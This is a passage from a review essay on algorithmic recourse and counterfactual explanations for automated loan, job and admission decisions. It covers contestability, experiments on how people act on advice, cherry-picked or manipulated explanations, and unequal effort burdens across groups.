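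Advice from different organisations can also conflict. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of an academic who fails to get any job. Research universities recommend publishing more, while small teaching colleges recommend building up a teaching record. Either plan might work, but the academic can't follow both.

They expect some readers to object that recourse distracts from poverty and insecurity, and that the people who most often need it have the least time and money to use it. They reply that recourse already exists but is shared unequally, since a wealthy driver can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled, and they want to share it more fairly. This is a good reason to care about recourse, but sending everyone advice won't be enough, because people with more time and money will find the advice easier to follow.

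### Real options

*From Explanation to Recommendation*, by Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, starts from the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen first developed. It judges how well off people are by what they are really free to do and be, which it calls their capabilities. Money is an imperfect measure of capabilities because people differ in what they can do with it. Someone with depression may need more resources than others to reach the same level of motivation.

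Applied to recourse, the argument runs:

1. People's well-being depends on their capabilities.
2. Being able to get a favourable decision is a capability.
3. A recommendation gives a person this capability only if they are really free to carry it out.
4. So designers should judge recommendations by whether they add to what people can really do.

On this view, Daniel can benefit from advice he decides not to follow, because the benefit is being able to get the loan if he wants it. He may look at what a year of saving would involve and conclude that the car isn't worth it.

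The argument also supports offering several options, since a lender rarely knows what an applicant can do. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien want the options to differ in the time and resources they require. They note that only 16 of the 60 methods in one survey tried to offer varied options. They also favour changes that help people in the rest of their lives, such as more education, over changes that only help with the application.

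The difficulty is in the third step, because a recommendation doesn't give Daniel any money. If he can save 10 this year, he could have done so without the letter, and he just didn't know that 10 would be enough. If he can't, the letter won't change that. Advice adds to people's real options only when ignorance was the obstacle. An applicant with nothing left after rent would need the lender to change its rule or someone to pay them more. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien don't deny this, and they say that offering recourse doesn't exempt a system from other ethical standards.

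The two accounts lead to different policies on very demanding advice. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would set an upper limit on difficulty, partly because people may blame themselves for failing to do something unreasonable. Above the limit, the organisation would still describe the easiest route but warn that it is probably too demanding. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien worry that organisations don't know enough to make that judgement, and that people may wrongly conclude a route is too hard for them. A lender could avoid the problem by describing what the route involves, such as two years of evening classes, and letting the applicant judge.

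### Getting a new decision or overturning the old one

Both arguments are about what the applicant can do next if the refusal stands, but some applicants would rather have it withdrawn. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call a decision contestable if the person has information that gives them grounds to demand that it be revoked. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review, not prove that the decision was wrong.

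In one example, an employer's model rejects a job applicant, Kenji, but would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. The extra year is the smaller change by the employer's measure, so a standard search would report only that. This is useful advice. Kenji can't change his race, but the fact about race is his best ground for a challenge because it shows that his chances depended on something that should not have counted.

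Most methods for finding recourse exclude features like race before the search begins, so they would never produce the statement Kenji needs to challenge the decision. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to use such a statement even if race was not the main reason for his rejection. Their view conflicts with that of Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who want organisations to give the explanation that best helps people understand why the decision was made.

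Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual explanation cannot be expected to serve both recourse and contestation, because the features that should not count tend to be ones people can't easily change. The lender's headscarf rule is one exception, since an applicant could easily meet it but also has good grounds to challenge it.

An explanation can also serve both aims when the data are wrong. In another example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. If the bank tells her the ratio it requires, she either finds that she already meets it, which exposes an error, or knows what ratio she has to reach. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest that denial letters cover both possibilities, with instructions for appealing and a deadline for making the changes. But this catches an error only if the explanation mentions the feature that the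 bank has wrong. Huang and Grote point out that it would be easier to show Aisha her whole record and ask her to confirm it.

Discrimination takes more work to find. A model might reject a black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would have made no difference. Finding this requires a test that changes both at once. Two such features give three combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023, even if each feature has only one alternative value. Testing them all could still miss a model that discriminates indirectly, for example by using postcodes in a segregated city.

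Some challenges also depend on facts that the model doesn't have. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and employers rejected him after a personality test. Knowing that a better test score would have got him an interview would help his case. But he would also have to show that his illness caused the low score and that it had little bearing on his work. He had reports from previous jobs to support the second point. Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The limit would protect private data and the model. Huang and Grote leave open how much an organisation should have to spend on this.

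### Speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, bases both aims on a single interest, which she calls informed self-advocacy. It has two parts, being able to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers, and being able to fit one's behaviour to their rules. Contestation mainly serves the first and recourse the second. Her argument is that:

1. Informed self-advocacy is morally important in institutions that have power over people and that people have not freely chosen to deal with.
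2. Opaque decisions seriously threaten it.
3. To protect it, people need explanations of the rules, covering both what justifies them and how they produce decisions.
4. Institutions can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost, so people have a right to them.

The first premise clearly covers a tax authority. Whether it covers a lender is less clear, because a refused borrower can try another one. But if most lenders rely on similar data, going elsewhere may not help much, and few people can buy a house without borrowing.

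Critics have focused on whether explanations are necessary and feasible. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Huang and Grote report that other critics want independent institutions to check that models are safe, much as regulators do for medicines. That might protect Kenji better than any letter, since he wouldn't have to suspect discrimination and then find evidence of it. But it would do little for Aisha if the bank's model is sound and only her record is wrong, because an inspector who checks the model as a whole has no reason to look at her income.

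### Does the advice lead to better applications?

People often find it easier to act on a target than on a list of reasons, but a target can also distract them from a better plan. Upadhyay and colleagues tested this in three experiments, with 100, 100 and 102 people in the final analyses. Participants acted as career counsellors for fictional students whom an employer had turned down for paid internships. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills. Participants chose up to four courses for each student from a three-semester timetable, and each course added one star.

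The students needed to qualify quickly because they were struggling to pay rent and might have to drop out. Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents if the student could reapply successfully after one semester, 5 cents after two and 1 cent after three, though in practice two semesters was the fastest possible.

The employer's feedback took several forms. A counterfactual explanation described a set of star ratings that would have got the student hired. Reason codes listed the three most important skills in order. In the second experiment, bars also showed how much each skill counted, and in the third, participants saw two counterfactual explanations side by side.

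The researchers also varied the timetable, so that students could sometimes take the courses implied by the explanation within two semesters and at other times needed three, although a different set would have worked in two. The employer's model had no information about the timetable, just as a lender's model has none about an applicant's childcare.

| Feedback | Successful reapplications | Semesters when the timetable suited the advice | Semesters when it didn't |
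|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Ranked list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| Bars | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| Ranked list | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| **Experiment 3** | | | |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| Ranked list | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

A single counterfactual explanation did not significantly increase the success rate. When its advice didn't fit the timetable, it made successful students wait longer, because most participants followed the advice closely and overlooked the faster plan. With the ranked list, more participants skipped a skill that was only available late and made up for it with other skills.

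Two counterfactual explanations raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points. They also saved time when one of them fitted into two semesters (2.13 semesters on average, against 2.34 with the list). When neither fitted, participants mostly chose one of them anyway. Even so, about three-quarters of participants preferred the counterfactual explanations to the list in the first and third experiments. People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to which explanation will help them most.

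The researchers designed the awkward timetable to make the advice slow to follow, so the results show that counterfactual explanations can mislead people but not how often they do. The students could also improve every skill on the ranked list, which is often not true of the reasons in real denial notices. Cheon and colleagues found that when lenders list their reasons for refusing credit, changing any one of them alone often wouldn't lead to approval. Real applicants might therefore do much worse with a list than the students did. Since two counterfactual explanations got the most students hired, a lender might do best to give applicants a few options along with the ranked reasons, so that they can work out another plan if none of the options suits them.

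### Doing as told and losing anyway

Some recommended changes, such as getting a degree, take years, and good advice can stop working in that time. De Toni, Teso and colleagues show, mathematically and in experiments, that recourse can fail over time unless the world stays the same, which they consider unlikely. This applies even to methods that account for how one change causes others and allow for some uncertainty.

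Competition can defeat people's efforts even if the model never changes. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated 100 applicants competing for 10 places in each of 50 rounds. The ten with the highest scores got places and left. The rest learned how to reach the lowest successful score, and some acted on it before the next round, when between 8 and 12 newcomers also arrived. The researchers measured how often the advice kept its promise:

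> reliability = people who reached the earlier passing score and got a place ÷ everyone refused earlier who reached that score

Suppose there are 10 places and the lowest successful score last year was 100. This year, 12 people who were denied last year have raised their scores to exactly 100, and 4 newcomers score higher. The newcomers take 4 places, which leaves 6 for the 12 who followed the advice. Reliability is 6/12, or 50%.

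In one version of the simulation, everyone who acted followed the advice exactly. The advice's reliability fell close to zero when people had at least about an even chance of acting and nine or more newcomers arrived in each round, partly because many people aimed for the same score and tied. When people could overshoot or fall short, the advice was more reliable overall, but its reliability often varied a lot from round to round. In some versions, the passing score fell, so the advice worked but people did more than they needed to.

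Fonseca and colleagues used invented applicants, so these figures don't predict how often advice fails in practice. Their simulation also fits a university, which has to rank people for a fixed number of places, better than a lender with enough money to approve everyone who meets its standard. With such a lender, other applicants' savings needn't affect Daniel's chances.

A binding promise of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed would protect Daniel if the lender changed its standard. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would either let such a promise expire on a set date or apply the more lenient of the old and new rules. But a university can't keep such a promise to 12 people if it has only 10 places. Even if only 8 people met the terms, keeping it might mean turning away newcomers with higher scores.

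If several organisations offer places, some coordination might help. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, consider applicants whom every lender has rejected and lenders that can each take only a limited number. Suppose two lenders have one place each:

| | Effort to qualify at lender A | Effort to qualify at lender B |
|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 5 | 6 |
| Second applicant | 5 | 15 |

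If the two applicants were advised separately, both would aim for lender A, and one would fail. Both can get a loan if one of them goes to lender B instead. The total effort would be 11 if the first applicant went to B and 20 if the second did.

Khotanlou and colleagues used a public credit dataset to calculate the best matches between 200 people and 15 simulated lenders. They gave each match a value that fell as the required effort rose. When places were distributed unevenly among the lenders, the best matching achieved 84.1% of the value people would have got if everyone could use their easiest option. Moving places to the lenders where people needed them raised this to 100%, and a compromise that moved fewer places reached 94.8%.

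These results come from calculations with no human participants, and there were as many places as people. With fewer places, some people would miss out however good the planning was. The method also needs a central planner who can direct applicants and move capacity between lenders. Competing banks are unlikely to accept one, although a public body that allocates university places might be able to act as one.

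### A better score or a better borrower

Suppose Ruth saves another 10 over the next year. Her score rises to 100, and she also has money to fall back on if she misses a month's wages. Now suppose she instead borrows 10 from her brother the day before applying and returns it the day after. The lender's model gives her the same score, but she is no more likely to repay. In *Algorithmic Recourse for Long-Term Improvement* (2025), Kanamori, Kobayashi and colleagues distinguish between a change that only turns the prediction from no to yes and one that also improves the real outcome, which for a loan means that the borrower repays. They credit the idea of improvement to 2023 work by König and colleagues.

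Sullivan and Verreault-Julien don't see why gaming a system should be a problem from the user's point of view. If the aim is to give people more options, a trick that gets them the loan is one more option. They accept that there may be reasons to prevent gaming, but not ones based on the user's own well-being. Their view is plausible for a job that the applicant can do well, but less so for a loan, because a borrower who gets a loan through a trick and then defaults may be worse off than if the lender had refused. Gaming can also harm other applicants, since the lender may respond to the defaults by raising its standard.

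It can also be hard to say what counts as gaming. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call changing one's name to Jared manipulation, but they think a black applicant who changes their name to get employers to take their CV seriously may be justified, because the system is unfair. The new name wouldn't make the applicant any better at the job, but the old one shouldn't have counted against them. Advice to change it might get this applicant hired, but a successful challenge to the system could also help later applicants with similar names.

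For loans, a lender could try to learn which advice leads to real improvement. Kanamori and colleagues propose a system that recommends a change, waits to see whether the person repays, and uses the result to advise later applicants. It looks for the recommendation with the best overall chance of success:

> chance of success = chance that the person makes the change × chance that they then repay

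If 80% of people would make an easy change but only half of them would then repay, the chance that a person does both is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If 60% would make a harder change and 90% of them would repay, the chance is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The system would recommend the harder change, whereas a standard search would choose the easier one as long as both led to approval.

In simulations with three public datasets, the new methods generally led to more real improvement than earlier ones without requiring much more effort. A real lender might have to wait two years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and it would learn nothing from people who ignored the advice. The first applicants would also get untested advice, and some would default on loans the lender had encouraged them to qualify for.

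## Can a named alternative make an unjust denial seem acceptable?

Advice about what to change can work as promised and still hide an injustice. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender called Bob whose model considers income, gender and years in work. When the model rejects Alice and she asks why, Bob writes that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. His explanation seems reasonable to her. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and gets the loan.

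Everything in Bob's letter was true, and it gave Alice information and something she could do, so it might well have scored highly in the experiments on named alternatives. But she lost two years because of it, and the model still counts gender against women who apply.

### The reason and the advice

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue against what they call the recourse-first view, which holds that explanations people can act on are ethically better than explanations they can't. They think organisations should put understanding first. Their main example is a 65-year-old whose bank refuses a loan mainly because of age, but would have approved it if the applicant had $50,000 less debt and a higher income.

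On the recourse-first view, the bank should write about the applicant's debt and income. The applicant may then blame their own finances, and the bank may never have to defend its rule about age.

The advice may not even work. If the applicant can pay off $10,000 a year, clearing $50,000 will take five years. By then they will be 70, and their age may count against them even more. An applicant who knew the main reason for the denial could predict this.

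### The landlord's explanation

In Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's other example, a fire spreads quickly through an apartment building and leaves several units uninhabitable. The fire chief tells the landlord that the main reason was flammable building material that broke the safety regulations. When the tenants ask what happened, the landlord could say that the fire would not have spread if the building had met the regulations. The tenants couldn't have done anything about that, but they could use the explanation to claim damages. Or the landlord could say that the fire would not have spread if the tenants had kept furniture and books away from the walls and put in several fountain walls. This explanation is also true, and the tenants could take those steps in their next apartment.

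Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that the example is rather silly, but the advice is absurd for a reason that also applies to loans. Telling tenants how to arrange their furniture makes sense only if the building is sound. Telling applicants how to satisfy a model also assumes that the model is fair and reliable, which may be what is in doubt.

The analogy is weaker in one respect. The landlord broke a safety rule, and tenants aren't responsible for what the walls are made of. A lender that expects borrowers to have savings has usually broken no rule, and borrowers are normally responsible for managing their own money. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that the applicant is sometimes responsible. So the fire example shows that actionable advice can shift responsibility to the wrong person, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

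They think this can happen even when the model works well. A defendant may get a high score from COMPAS, the program in the bail survey, partly because of how the police patrol their neighbourhood, and advice to the individual won't mention that. Budde and colleagues have a similar worry about recourse that ignores people's individual limits. People may get the blame for failing to overturn a decision when they had no option they could carry out, and a disadvantage shared by a whole group starts to look like personal failures. Daniel's letter is a mild case, because it tells him to save another 10 but doesn't mention the factory that closed.

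### What the advice assumes about people's lives

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also think recourse advice hides assumptions about how people live. Suppose a lender writes that it would have approved a teacher who had made a career in engineering. The teacher would have to retrain, find work in a crowded job market and perhaps get past employers who discriminate, but the lender mentions none of this. The advice may also make slow changes sound quick, as when a bank suggests having $50,000 less debt. And it can imply a judgement about how people should live. For some people, advice to cut non-essential spending would mean cutting donations to their church or spending on family gatherings, which they may consider essential.

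Newer methods can still make such assumptions. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) give five plans that their software produced for a mortgage applicant with an income of $92,000 and a credit score of 662. One plan called for about 14 more credit-score points, $7,000 more income, a slightly smaller loan, a slightly lower ratio of debt to income, and a second person to share the mortgage. All five plans required the second person, because the software treats the number of borrowers as something an applicant can change. An applicant who lives alone is in effect told to find a partner, or a relative willing to take on the debt.

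### What defenders of recourse can reply

Advice tells people something true about the model, so a defender could say it also gives them some understanding. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh answer that understanding requires a grasp of the main things a result depends on. The moon's gravity slightly affects when an apple falls from a tree, but someone who knew only about the moon wouldn't understand why apples fall. The 65-year-old who hears only about debt is in a similar position, though debt presumably matters much more to a loan than the moon does to an apple.

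Another reply is that people who need a loan may care more about getting it than about who was at fault. Alice might reasonably have preferred a raise to a lawsuit. This is a good reason to tell her about the raise, but it doesn't justify leaving out the fact about gender, because then Bob has made the choice for her.

The best reply is that a letter can give both an explanation and advice. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think organisations should always give an explanation that aims at understanding and, where advice would differ from that explanation, add the advice and call it a recommendation. The bank could tell the 65-year-old that it refused the loan mainly because of their age, and that it would still approve the loan if they had less debt and more income. Participants in the experiment about Kim, the refused loan applicant, would probably have liked this. American lenders already have to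 disclose their principal reasons, at least on request, so they would only need to add the advice.

Giving both explanations prevents deliberate omission, but someone still has to identify the main reason. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh offer no method for this. They suggest looking for features that matter across many applicants, and concede that counterfactual explanations may be the wrong tool. Applicants may also skim the reason and concentrate on the advice. The people who acted as career counsellors did something similar when they followed an employer's target and overlooked a faster plan.

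### Choosing among true explanations

A single refusal by a complicated model can have thousands of true counterfactual explanations, and the organisation decides which to send. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh warn of explanation hacking, named after p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until they get a publishable result. A company could similarly keep searching until it finds an explanation that hides a bias. It could even give different explanations to the applicant and to others with an interest in the decision. Tailoring explanations to people's preferences makes this easier, because it gives the company a legitimate-sounding reason to keep searching. They propose a remedy from the debate about p-hacking, which is that designers should register their methods and assumptions in advance and stick to them, even when an applicant won't like the result.

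Hinns and colleagues' definition of cherry-picking makes such a promise precise. The lender chooses in advance its models, its search methods and a rule for ranking the explanations they produce. It has cherry-picked if it sends any explanation except the one ranked first. Bob had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes. His letter changed two features and "If you had been a man" changes only one, so he broke his own rule.

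But a lender can look at the explanations first and announce its ranking rule afterwards. In another of their examples, the explanation with the fewest changes involves gender. If the lender ranks by the total size of the changes instead, an explanation that leaves gender out narrowly comes first. Both rules are common in the research literature, so an auditor told only about the second would have little reason to object.

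Hinns and colleagues tested how well an auditor could detect cherry-picked explanations with different amounts of access. Even with full access to the procedure, the auditor often couldn't tell them from ordinary ones, because honest explanations already varied so much in quality. The researchers conclude that regulators should rely more on standard, repeatable procedures than on catching cherry-picking afterwards.

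Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, had already shown that a dishonest organisation could go further and build a misleading model. They trained models on data about loans and violent crime so that an auditor comparing two groups would find the advice equally demanding for both. The model's owner could still give one group much easier advice, in some cases requiring a twentieth of the change, and the models were no less accurate. This was possible because the methods used to search for advice can give very different answers when the data barely change. Simpler models and some randomness in the search made the manipulation harder. The experiments don't show that any lender has done this.

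*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys more than 300 publications and concludes that explanations produced after a decision can't be used to certify that a model's reasoning is fair. In its example, a model approves two applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic but counts debt more heavily against one of them, which a test that compares only approvals would not detect. The survey's conclusion means that a convincing denial letter gives an applicant weak evidence that the decision was sound.

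### Equal approval, unequal effort

A lender can also send honest letters, approve two groups equally often, and still ask far more of one group. Suppose the lender that scores applicants by doubling their income and adding their savings has four applicants from each of two groups. Each applicant has savings of 10, and so needs an income of 45 for approval.

| | Incomes | Approved | Extra income the others need | Average |
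|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 41, 43, 47, 49 | 2 of 4 | 4 and 2 | 3 |
| Group B | 37, 41, 49, 53 | 2 of 4 | 8 and 4 | 6 |

Both groups have the same average income and the same approval rate. But incomes in group B are more spread out, so its refused members would have to raise their incomes by twice as much to be approved.

This is a small version of an example in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020). In the original, the model makes no mistakes and passes several standard fairness tests, yet refused members of one group are on average twice as far from approval as those of the other.

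They propose two measures of this kind of unfairness. For one, they find the least effort that would get each refused person approved, average it within each group, and take the difference between the groups, which here is 6 − 3 = 3. The calculation includes knock-on effects, so if members of group B saved half of any extra income and members of group A saved none, group B would need only 4.8 on average and the gap would shrink to 1.8.

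An average can hide large differences between individuals, so the other measure compares the effort one person needs with the effort the same person would have needed as a member of the other group. This is closer to what most people mean by discrimination, but it is harder to calculate because it requires a causal model of how group membership affects income, savings and so on. In a case study using a public dataset, von Kügelgen and colleagues found unfairness on both measures.

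Averages over refused applicants also don't show how many people a lender refuses. Suppose 100 people in one group need 10 units of effort between them, while 1,000 people in another group of the same size need 100. The average is 0.1 in both, although ten times as many people in the second group need to improve. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) uses these figures to argue that fair recourse depends partly on who gets refused. It adds that some people have to make changes only because the system judged them wrongly. In the earlier example of a lender that lost money on one borrower in five, the other four would have repaid, but a lender using a standard letter would tell all five to improve.

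Fang and colleagues looked for unequal effort in American mortgages. They use the term "masked inequality" for cases where, for example, one group tends to need $400 more income for approval and otherwise comparable people need only $200 more, even though the decisions pass standard fairness tests. Their data covered 9,195 people who took out mortgages in 2018. Women and men had almost the same default rates (6.9% and 6.8%) and credit scores, but the women had lower incomes and smaller loans.

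The researchers trained a model to approve women and men at the same rate, but the women it refused still tended to need more effort to gain approval than the men it refused. The size of this difference varied widely across five runs: the largest gap between the shares of women and men below any given level of effort averaged 12.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 9.3. When the researchers also trained the model to reduce the difference in average effort, that difference fell by more than half with little loss of accuracy. A version that allowed for knock-on effects cut it by more than 90%, but predicted less accurately and increased expected losses.

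Everyone in the data had got a mortgage, and "refused" means that the model would have turned them down, so the study doesn't show what real refused applicants face. Fang and colleagues also say that a gap in effort doesn't prove unfair treatment, since one group may have more members who are unlikely to repay. They treat the gap as a reason to check whether another model could meet the lender's needs while requiring less effort from that group.

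Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that subsidies or tax breaks for a disadvantaged group may sometimes be a better remedy than changing the model. These would move some of the burden from the applicant to the state.

People can also receive different kinds of advice. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) describes two people with similar finances who are both refused a loan. One learns that a salary increase of 10,000 would be enough, and the other that they need a co-signer and a better credit score. The researchers' software is designed to give similar people similar advice while also giving different groups the same chance of success and the same range of options, though these aims can conflict.

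Applicants are unlikely to notice any of this. A woman who reads that she needs $400 more in income can't tell from the letter that a man in her position would need only $200.

### Whose goal is it?

All these measures gauge how hard the loan is to get, on the assumption that the applicant wants it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, thinks recourse therefore starts too late. Ji borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big decisions that change a person, are hard to undo, and mean giving up another possible life. She contrasted it with converting, where someone pushes a person into a new outlook, and drifting, where small steps lead a person into a life they never decided on.

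Applied to recourse, the argument runs:

1. People often face big decisions before they know what they want.
2. By ranking, scoring and recommending, AI systems influence which futures seem desirable and realistic.
3. Recourse usually begins once the goal is fixed, such as a loan, a job or a university place, and helps people reach it.
4. So people can have options at every step without having really chosen where they are going.

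Ji gives the example of a student who takes up computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree leads to. Something similar could happen to the teacher whose lender prefers engineers. Each step towards engineering might seem sensible, and after several years the teacher would have a mortgage and a career they never wanted for its own sake.

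Ji thinks disadvantaged people are most at risk. Someone without savings or well-informed friends may have no other advice to weigh against a recommendation, and less to fall back on if it turns out badly. Ji proposes three duties for organisations: to admit what their systems can't predict about a person's life, to fit their guidance to people's actual circumstances, and to help people return to paths they gave up because of bad guidance. The last could mean keeping records of the assumptions behind a recommendation and offering second chances.

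The argument is most convincing for advice that takes years to follow and changes a person's life. It is weak in Sarah's case, because she can drive less at night without becoming a different person. Most applicants also chose their goal before the lender wrote to them, and few would want a bank to question whether they should buy a house. Ji supports the argument with philosophy and individual cases, so it is not clear how often advice makes people drift.

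### Do people stop objecting?

Hidden reasons and unequal burdens would matter less if applicants recognized them. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) provides some relevant evidence from three experiments in which people could repeatedly apply to a lender and improve their chances over time.

Participants played small business owners. They started with a random credit score and 600 coins, which they could later exchange for money. Each application cost 50 coins, and an approval earned 100. After the first application, they could apply up to nine more times. Before each new application, they could pay 5 coins for a chance (44% in the first experiment) to raise their credit score by one level.

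A fair model approved between 15% and 85% of applications, depending on credit score. An unfair model raised the approval rate by 10 percentage points for people in a red group and lowered it by 10 for people in a blue group. After each application, participants saw charts of how often the model approved each group, so they could see the bias.

In the first experiment, people facing the unfair model behaved much like people facing the fair one. Both groups tried to improve 4.11 times on average, and they applied 6.58 times to the unfair model and 6.23 times to the fair one. The blue group did not apply reliably less often, even though the bias made applying a worse bet for them. At a credit score of 600 to 650, an application gained an average of 7 coins under the fair model (57% × 100 − 50) but lost an average of 3 coins for someone in the blue group under the unfair one (47% × 100 − 50).

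The blue group did notice the unfairness. Participants rated the model on six statements, for a total between 6 and 30. The fair model averaged 18.77. The unfair model averaged 19.0 in the red group and 17.0 in the blue group. The other experiments varied how hard it was to improve and replaced the colours with participants' own gender, with women at a disadvantage. After adjusting for things like credit score and attitude to risk, the researchers estimated how much lower the disadvantaged group rated the model than people who faced the fair one:

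| Experiment | People | Difference in fairness rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue groups | 368 | −1.41 | −2.78 to −0.11 |
| Low scores easier to improve | 328 | −0.63 | −1.94 to 0.61 |
| Low scores harder to improve | 385 | −2.14 | −3.35 to −0.89 |
| Women and men | 416 | −1.38 | −2.65 to −0.16 |

These are mild reactions to a model that visibly approved the other group 20 percentage points more often at the same credit score. In the last experiment, the unfair model favoured men, who rated it 18.92, about the same as the 18.90 that participants gave the fair model.

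The two middle rows come closest to testing whether a chance to improve makes people object less. The disadvantaged group minded the bias less when people with low scores could improve easily, as one would expect if hope makes unfairness easier to bear. But the intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

None of these experiments tested a named alternative, and the model's denials came without reasons. All participants could try to improve, so there was no comparison group without that chance. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people could only stay or leave, and whether the system favoured their group did affect how long they stayed. Comparing that experiment with the later ones suggests that a chance to improve keeps people applying to a lender that treats them unfairly.

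Gemalmaz and Yin warn companies not to treat continued use as a sign of fairness. They also suggest that a company with an unfair model might offer customers advice on how to improve as "a temporary solution to maintain user retention" while it works on the problem. They stress that this is no substitute for fixing the model, but a company whose customers keep applying has less reason to fix it quickly.

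### Testing for misplaced acceptance

An applicant's beliefs don't determine whether a lender was entitled to refuse them, or did so properly. An explanation that makes refusals more acceptable does good when the refusals are sound but harm when they are unjust. Huang and Grote say that recourse advice can give people grounds to trust that they can avoid an unfavourable decision. Alice was right to trust Bob's advice in this sense, because it worked, but she was wrong to think the refusal had been proper.

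Acceptance can be misplaced because the letter hides the reason, as Bob's did, even though Alice judged sensibly from what she knew. It can also be misplaced because the letter gives the reason but the advice distracts from it. Giving both explanations would prevent concealment but not distraction.

To tell these apart, researchers would need some refusals they know to be unjust, perhaps because the model penalises women, and others they know to be sound. They would then vary whether the letter gives the main reason and whether it gives advice. If advice makes unjust refusals more acceptable only when the main reason is missing, the cause is concealment, but if it does so even when the letter plainly states that gender counted against the applicant, the cause is distraction.

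Participants would also need to believe they had something real to lose. In their experiment on gender, Gemalmaz and Yin told people that their bonus depended on the model's decisions, but paid everyone the same $3.30 so that women would not earn less. A study of unjust denials could do the same. It should ask participants separately whether the lender was entitled to use its rule and whether the outcome was fair.

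The most useful measure would be whether people challenge the decision. Researchers could let people pay a small fee for a review that overturns unjust refusals and upholds sound ones. Suppose that, among people given only the main reason, 30% ask for a review after a sound refusal and 60% after an unjust one. If adding advice on what they could have done differently cut these rates to 15% and 58%, it would mostly save people from paying for reviews they couldn't win. If it cut them to 15% and 30%, half of the people who would have had an unjust refusal overturned would no longer ask for a review.
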